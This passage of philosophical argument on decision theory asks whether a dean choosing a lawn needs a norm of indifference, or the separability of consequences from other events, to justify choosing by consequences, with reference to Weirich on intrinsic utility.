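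We need a second norm to exclude this case. It requires indifference between two worlds with the same consequences when their other events are equally good. The dean never has to choose between pasts, but she can compare them, and an ideal agent presumably has attitudes to both. The argument for this norm would be much the same as for the first, and it would face much the same difficulty about relations between the two parts.

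The dean doesn't need the second norm to make her decision, because the past is the same whatever she does. For a given O, the first norm makes the utility of each world a function of the utility of its consequences. But this ensures only that consequences of equal utility make worlds of equal utility. Better consequences could still make a worse world, as a better evening made a worse day when there was too much excitement.

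A dean who wants to choose the lawn because its consequences are better therefore needs those consequences to be separable from the other events. Weirich also defends separability for intrinsic utility. Separability implies the norm of indifference, but someone who thinks a world can contain too much of a good thing may accept that norm and reject separability.
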